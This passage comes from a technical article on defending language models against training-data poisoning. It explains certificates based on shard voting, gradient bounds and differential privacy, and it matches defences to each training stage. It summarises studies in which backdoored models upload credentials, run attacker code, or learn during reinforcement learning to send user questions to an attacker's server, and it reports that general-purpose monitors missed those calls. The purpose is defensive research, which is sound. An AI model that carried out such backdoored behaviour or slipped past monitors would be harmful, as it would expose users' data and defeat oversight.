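| Average length of an unsafe reply before poison could force its next token | 20–25 tokens | 18–22 tokens | 8–9 tokens |

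Eight stable tokens are about half a sentence. Ghitu and Wicker also certify batches of 100 prompts together, and with nine changes at least 92% of the first tokens in a batch stayed valid. This figure limits how many prompts one attacker can corrupt at once. It is less reassuring for a single prompt, because an attacker can use all nine changes to target it.

They conclude that supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than preference training. That may be true, but the two experiments also differed in the number of shards and the task. Models choosing from a list of tools have far fewer ways to disagree than models writing free text.

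The vote can also help where no certificate applies. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger question made the model bring up a chosen subject. In the most successful case, the trigger raised mentions of Tesla by 48.9 percentage points in a single model, but by only 5.7 points in the 20-model vote. Assuming the poison was spread evenly, it reached every shard, so majority voting alone doesn't explain the improvement. Each of the 20 models trained for 250 steps instead of 5,000 and saw about a twentieth as many poisoned examples. This would weaken the attack if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the 20 models may also have learned less of everything.

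### 250 documents in a pretraining corpus

Pretraining has no trustworthy starting model to share, so each shard has to teach a model everything. To certify an answer against the 250 inserted documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues, the vote needs a gap of

$$2 \times 250 + 1 = 501,$$

which takes at least 501 shards even if every model agrees. Dividing their largest corpus, of 260 billion tokens, by 501 leaves about 519 million tokens per shard. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 26 million parameters. The undivided corpus supported one with 13 billion, 500 times as many.

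The obstacle is that each of the 501 small models would be very weak, and voting cannot supply an ability that none of them has. Computation is not a problem. Training all of them would take about 1/500 of the computation needed to train the large model, and running them all on a prompt would take about as much as running the large one, since together they also have 13 billion parameters.

A larger corpus would help if the attacker still used only 250 documents. With 10 trillion tokens, each shard would have 20 billion, enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model. Giving every shard the 260 billion tokens that a 13-billion-parameter model needs would require a corpus of 130 trillion.

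These figures are optimistic, because models rarely agree unanimously on free text. If the leading token got 70% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the developer would need 835 shards. An attacker who edited 250 existing documents instead of adding new ones would raise the minimum to 1,001.

Splitting the corpus would also suppress rare knowledge. If a fact appears in ten documents, at most ten of the 501 models train on it, and the other 491 must answer without that training.

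The standard certificate assumes that a single change can flip a model's vote, so fewer shards would be enough if each model could provably withstand several changes. If flipping a vote took at least ten inserted documents, for example, an attacker would need at least 260 to flip 26 of 51 unanimous votes. Fifty-one shards would therefore cover 250 insertions, and each model could have about 255 million parameters.

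*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) provides such certificates for classifiers. On CIFAR10, its method certified up to 26.5% more label changes with 10 shards than the standard method did with 1,000. The exact proof covers only changed labels and treats the networks as infinitely wide, which makes them mathematically equivalent to a simpler kind of model. It therefore does not cover web pages inserted into the training data or transformers of finite width.

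### Tracking every model the attacker could produce

A developer could avoid splitting the data by calculating how far poison can shift a single model's parameters. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does this by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every parameter throughout training. Each step calculates the smallest and largest update that any permitted poison could cause, starting from any parameters within the current limits, and widens the limits to match. The final limits contain every model that the attacker could have produced. If all those models give the same answer to an input, that answer is certified.

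This usually makes training take less than twice as long. It works for several kinds of attack, including replacing examples and making small edits to many examples, but it assumes that the poison doesn't change the order of the training data.

The limits widen quickly. Each step must allow for new poison and all the uncertainty left by earlier steps, and the method takes the worst case for every parameter at once, which no single attack could achieve. If the existing uncertainty widened the limits by 1% per step, they would be about 21,000 times as wide after 1,000 steps. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that, for classifiers with several classes, the limits become useless within a few steps.

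Sosnin and colleagues compared a quick calculation with a nearly exact one on a toy model with ten parameters and one flipped label. The quick calculation took 2.2 seconds, while the nearly exact one took 54 minutes and gave limits about 22 times narrower. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, the quick calculation took seconds and a vote among 3,000 models took about 20 hours, but the vote gave stronger guarantees in every test. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining these two methods, since a vote with fewer shards would need tighter limits on each model.

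### Differential privacy

Privacy researchers have a related guarantee that already works at the scale of pretraining. A training method is differentially private if changing one example hardly affects the probability of any result. For datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $A$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \;\le\; e^{\lambda}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta,$$

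where $M$ is the training method. Smaller values of $\lambda$ (usually written $\varepsilon$ in this literature) and $\delta$ mean more privacy. The standard way to achieve this is to clip each example's gradient and add random noise to the sum.

Differential privacy is meant to stop a model from revealing anyone's data, but the inequality that defines it also limits poisoning. If clean training has probability $p$ of producing a model with a certain backdoor, then training with one poisoned example has probability at most $e^{\lambda}p + \delta$ of doing so, where $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are the privacy parameters.

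For $k$ poisoned examples, one applies the inequality $k$ times. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the result, known as group privacy, and uses it to certify predictions:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \;\le\; e^{k\lambda}\,p + \frac{e^{k\lambda}-1}{e^{\lambda}-1}\,\delta.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, ten poisoned examples can multiply the probability by at most $e$, or about 2.7. This is a strong guarantee, and it doesn't require shards or a vote. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of poisoned examples, $k$, while the number of shards needed for a vote grows in proportion to $k$.

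Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, is the main test of whether private pretraining can protect against realistic amounts of poison. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as the largest openly released language model trained privately from the start. Its guarantee has $\lambda \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, and the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose clean training would produce a certain backdoor with probability one in a million. The table shows the highest probability the guarantee allows after an attacker changes some sequences.

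| Sequences changed | Factor $e^{2k}$ | Highest probability of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 162,755 | 16% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | no limit |

At 13 sequences, the $\delta$ term alone exceeds 1, so the inequality no longer rules out even a backdoor that clean training would never produce. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted, at about 1,680 tokens each, would spread over roughly 500 sequences, which would make the factor $e^{1000}$. Sinha and colleagues also note that the pipeline can sample a document up to seven times, and that the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit.

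Covering 500 sequences as well as VaultGemma covers one would require a $\lambda$ about 500 times smaller, and the present level of privacy already makes the model much less useful. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. On a trivia test, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy on science topics of 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3. Some of these gaps may have other causes, because VaultGemma uses the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2.

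VaultGemma may be hard to poison even though its certificate is useless. Its batches contained about 518,000 sequences, and training probably used each sequence about four times. Because private training clips every gradient, 500 poisoned sequences could then directly move the parameters by a total of at most 0.4% of the longest possible single step, and the noise would hide part of that movement. Private training may therefore resist poison much better than anyone can prove, but confirming this would require planting backdoors in a model trained this way.

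The group formula is also loose because it uses only the two published numbers, while a direct analysis of many changed examples could use everything known about the noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) takes this approach, using the whole curve of possible trade-offs between $\lambda$ and $\delta$. Its method also adds noise to the input after training, so that one certificate covers both the poisoned data and small changes to the input. The experiments so far cover only MNIST and CIFAR10. A similar analysis would probably certify VaultGemma against more than a dozen sequences, but it is unclear whether it could reach 500.

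## Which protection fits which stage of training

A vote among 500 models is feasible for fine-tuning but hardly feasible for pretraining. Most other defences also suit some stages better than others, depending on who can insert data, how much data there is, and whether the developer has anything trustworthy to compare it with.

### Pretraining

Anyone who can publish on the web can add to a pretraining corpus, and no team could read all of it. At a minute per document, 100 million documents would take one person about 800 working years. Nearly all the documents are clean, but the developer has no sample known to be clean to compare the rest with. Many of the tools described so far require too much computation, since even one round of SEVER would triple the amount needed. Clipping each document's gradient is computationally feasible, and so are measures that act on the documents before training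 starts.

Deduplication, one of these measures, removes the copies when an attacker posts the same text thousands of times, but it is easy to get around. Hu and colleagues wrote one kind of poison on 10,000 topics in 50 styles, which gives 500,000 combinations. There were about as many poisoned documents, so a search for near-copies would probably have found few. Quality filters also let well-written poison through.

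A developer who records where each document came from can also limit how much any one source contributes. If the limit is $c$ documents per website and an attacker controls $m$ websites, the attacker can get at most $mc$ documents in. The Pravda network has over 15 million articles on 88 websites, so a limit of 1,000 per website would let in at most 88,000 of them. This reduction is useful against propaganda, since Graf and colleagues found in tests of brand preferences that the effect grew with its share of the data. It does little against backdoors, because keeping 88 websites below 250 documents in total would require a limit of two per website, which would discard most of the web.

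Provenance records could also support a stronger guarantee. In the shard-and-vote defence, the developer could assign whole websites to shards instead of single documents. Each website then affects only one model, however much it publishes, and a gap of $2k+1$ votes certifies an answer against $k$ hostile websites. For the Pravda network the gap is

$$2 \times 88 + 1 = 177.$$

If the models agree unanimously, 177 shards are enough, whereas counting 15 million articles one by one would take 30 million. With a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, each of the 177 shards would have 56 billion tokens, enough to train a model of about 2.8 billion parameters, which is still far too small for a frontier lab. The method also offers no advantage against an attacker who leaves 250 comments on 250 different websites, and attackers can buy new domain names cheaply.

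### Supervised fine-tuning

Fewer people can insert fine-tuning data. They include contractors, the publishers of public datasets, and anyone inside the company with access to the files. Developers also often start from someone else's model and inherit whatever its supplier trained into it. For example, Cursor, which makes coding software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from another company.

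In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers described in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed experiment with poisoned checkpoints. It fine-tuned open models on poisoned coding sessions, which made them worse at coding. A short round of reinforcement learning then restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor. The attack worked up to 96.2% of the time, and some poisoned models beat the clean baseline on standard benchmarks, so a developer choosing by benchmark score might prefer them. However, this attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process, which is far more control than a contractor has by slipping in a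 few examples.

The developer's main advantage at this stage is the small dataset. One person can read 50,000 examples in about five months at a minute each, which a large lab can easily manage. Reading should catch an example in which the assistant contacts an unfamiliar server, but it would not have caught the lists of numbers that Clarke and colleagues used to pass on a habit of answering in German.

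Gradient filters, representation filters, influence scores and certificates based on voting are also feasible here. For voting, the developer could put each contractor's data in a separate shard and train one model on each shard. If there are 11 contractors and the models vote 8 to 3, the answer is certified against any two corrupt contractors, no matter how many examples they poisoned. The vote would be less accurate if the contractors supplied different kinds of data, because each model would then lack some of the skills.

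None of this protects against a backdoor in the starting model. The easiest response is to fine-tune on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They gave three coding models a backdoor that uploads a file of credentials when a certain comment appears in the code. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean coding sessions, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 clean tasks. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 triggered prompts.

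| Parameters | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but 7% is still dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. To see what determines how much survives, let $\ell_b$ be the loss on backdoored examples and $g$ the gradient of the loss on clean ones. A small clean training step changes the backdoor loss to approximately

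$$\ell_b(\theta - \eta g) \approx \ell_b(\theta) - \eta\, g \cdot \nabla \ell_b(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, clean training raises the backdoor loss and the backdoor fades. If they are perpendicular, it stays as it was. Zhan and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this by adjusting the model before releasing it. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack then still worked 74% of the time after clean fine-tuning.

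Their largest model is a less convincing example because a developer who ran a software benchmark on it would probably have rejected it. Once backdoored, it solved 6.7% of the tasks, compared with 33.7% for the original. The models that Syros and colleagues poisoned had no such defect, so their experiment is more worrying on this point.

### Preference training

In preference training, an attacker may be able to write the replies or only to judge them. If the lab's own model writes both replies and outside workers only pick the better one, a corrupt worker can change labels but not text. Certificates are much stronger against this kind of attacker, as Levine and Feizi found with photos.

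The lab can also use majority voting, one of the simplest tools in robust statistics. If three people judge each pair, one corrupt worker can't overturn a choice on which the other two agree. If five people judge it, overturning a choice on which the honest judges agree takes three corrupt workers. This multiplies the cost of labelling but needs no extra training. It doesn't help if the attacker wrote one of the replies and honest judges preferred it.

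Ghitu and Wicker found that the guarantees are weak when the attacker can also change the text. Clean preference data also does little to remove an existing backdoor. In the most successful attack by Hu and colleagues, which poisoned only the pretraining data, the largest model produced the malicious command for 92.0% of prompts before preference training and 91.3% after it. Their preference data was about safety in conversation, so it was unlikely to affect commands in a terminal.

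### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so an attacker doesn't need to insert any. That data depends on behavior the model learned in earlier stages and on what its tools return, and an attacker may have influenced both.

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, planted a habit of this kind in two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. They poisoned the fine-tuning data so that the model would occasionally send the user's question to a server controlled by the attacker and use the reply. After fine-tuning, the models did this in 0–0.2% of responses. They then ran ordinary reinforcement learning with clean tasks and an honest reward, and the rate rose to 40–98% on prompts like those used in training and 13–30% on held-out tests.

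The attack works because the server returns correct answers. The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each task several times. It compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$ of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. Suppose the model tries a hard question four times, failing the three times it works alone and succeeding the one time it asks the server, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then $A_i$ is −0.58 for each failure and 1.73 for the answer from the server, so training reinforces asking the server. If the model can solve the question by itself every time, $A_i$ is zero for all four answers and training does not reinforce asking the server.

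The habit has to appear at least once before training can reward it. With the settings for Qwen3-8B, each training step produces 64 responses. A habit that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about every 156 steps, and one that occurs once in a million would probably not appear in 600 steps. This fits the results of Lai and colleagues, in which Qwen3-8B made no calls to the server during the first 144 steps but made them in almost every response by step 300. A second version, fine-tuned with less poison, never started making them.

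The conditions favoured the attacker. The training environment allowed connections to outside servers, the tasks came from public datasets, and the server held the correct answer to every question in both training and testing. A real attacker would know fewer of the answers, and many labs may block outside connections.

The server can also change how the model behaves when it isn't using the server. In one experiment, the server's replies included insecure code, which the model copied along with the correct answer. The share of insecure code on held-out prompts rose from 6% to 72% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 2% for an unpoisoned model. A similar attempt to make Claude Haiku 4.5 recommend a brand of 3D printer failed because the model recognised the advertisement and refused to copy it, although it still sent questions to the server.

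Reinforcement learning doesn't strengthen every backdoor. Uploading credentials earned no reward in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, and the success rates in the table hardly changed during that stage. In one other test, with the trigger placed early in the session, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but that is only six more prompts out of 100 and could be chance.

Outlier-resistant estimators suit this stage poorly. A trimmed mean would block the attack in the example above by discarding the single successful answer, but it would also discard a rare answer in which the model had discovered a better method on its own. Reinforcement learning is supposed to find such answers.

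### Guarantees that lapse between stages

A correct guarantee for fine-tuning can still fail to prevent this amplification. Suppose a certificate proves that poison can't change the model's most likely response to a prompt. The certificate doesn't cover less likely responses, such as one with a probability of 0.1%, but reinforcement learning samples many responses and may find that one. Bounds on clean risk have the same weakness, because they limit the average loss on fine-tuning data, while reinforcement learning maximises reward.

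Testing between stages isn't sufficient protection either. If a developer tries 500 prompts and sees no calls to the server, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), and Lai and colleagues started with rates below that.

A voting-based certificate still holds after later training only if the models stay separate. If each model is trained separately through the clean later stages, it still depends on only one shard of the original data, so the same vote-counting argument applies to the final answers. This requires 500 runs of reinforcement learning instead of one.

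Differential privacy carries over more easily to later stages of training. Its inequality holds for every set of trained models, including the set of pretrained models that later training on clean data would turn into backdoored agents. A guarantee for pretraining therefore also covers the finished agent, as long as the later data is clean. However, VaultGemma's guarantee covers only a handful of poisoned sequences.

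Developers often add a term to reinforcement learning that can limit amplification directly. It penalises the model for moving away from $\pi_0$, its distribution of responses before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0).$$

The best $\pi$ gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the odds of any behaviour can therefore grow by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. This guarantee connects one stage to the next, at least for a model that reaches the optimum. But Lai and colleagues used $\beta = 0.04$ for Qwen3-8B, which allows a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion (ignoring GRPO's rescaling of the rewards). Keeping a behaviour that starts in 0.1% of responses below 1% would require a $\beta$ of about 0.43. That penalty would also hold back any good method that the model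 used in only 0.1% of its responses.

### Proofs and tests among the practical measures

Banerjee, a policy researcher, warns that poisoned examples may leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final model." This is a good reason to keep provenance records, because a developer who later discovers a backdoor can at least trace and remove everything from the same source. But records alone can't establish that data is clean, and a source with a good history can still turn hostile.

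Microsoft has developed a scanner for models whose training data is unavailable. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models are hard to detect because they behave normally under almost all conditions. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner looks for leaked training data and unusual patterns in the model's attention, the mechanism that relates words to each other. It needs access to the model's parameters and can't repair a model, so the usual response to a warning is to discard the model. It gives up formal guarantees to handle the many models on public sites.

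For reinforcement learning, Lai and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, recommend monitoring which tools the model uses during training and testing the model again afterwards. General-purpose monitors did badly in their experiments. Llama Guard 3, a model that flags harmful text, marked 13 of 409 responses as unsafe, and none of those was a call to the server. A language model asked to review transcripts raised 22 alarms, one of them correct. The researchers think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably notice them. Blocking connections to unapproved servers would be simpler, since this attack fails if the model can't reach the server.

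The table sorts the main measures by what supports them.

| Measure | Stage | What has been proved |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Any, if a trusted original exists | The file is the same as the original |
| Limit on documents per source | Pretraining | A maximum number of poisoned documents per source, but not their effect |
| Deduplication and quality filters | Pretraining | Nothing against varied, well-written poison |
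| Gradient filters such as SEVER | Fine-tuning | Low clean risk, if the loss is convex |
| Vote among separate models | Fine-tuning and preference training | Up to $k$ changes can't alter a certified output |
| Several judges per pair | Preference training | A corrupt minority can't overturn a choice on which the others agree |
| Clean fine-tuning of an inherited model | Fine-tuning | Nothing; success in tests varies |
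| Scanning a model's parameters | Before adopting a model | Nothing; tests only |
| Penalty for leaving the earlier model | Reinforcement learning | A limit on amplification, far too loose at the strength tested |
| Review of tool calls | Reinforcement learning | Nothing; general-purpose reviewers failed in tests |

A developer can also check a deployed agent's commands before they run, which may stop a harmful action whichever stage the backdoor came from.
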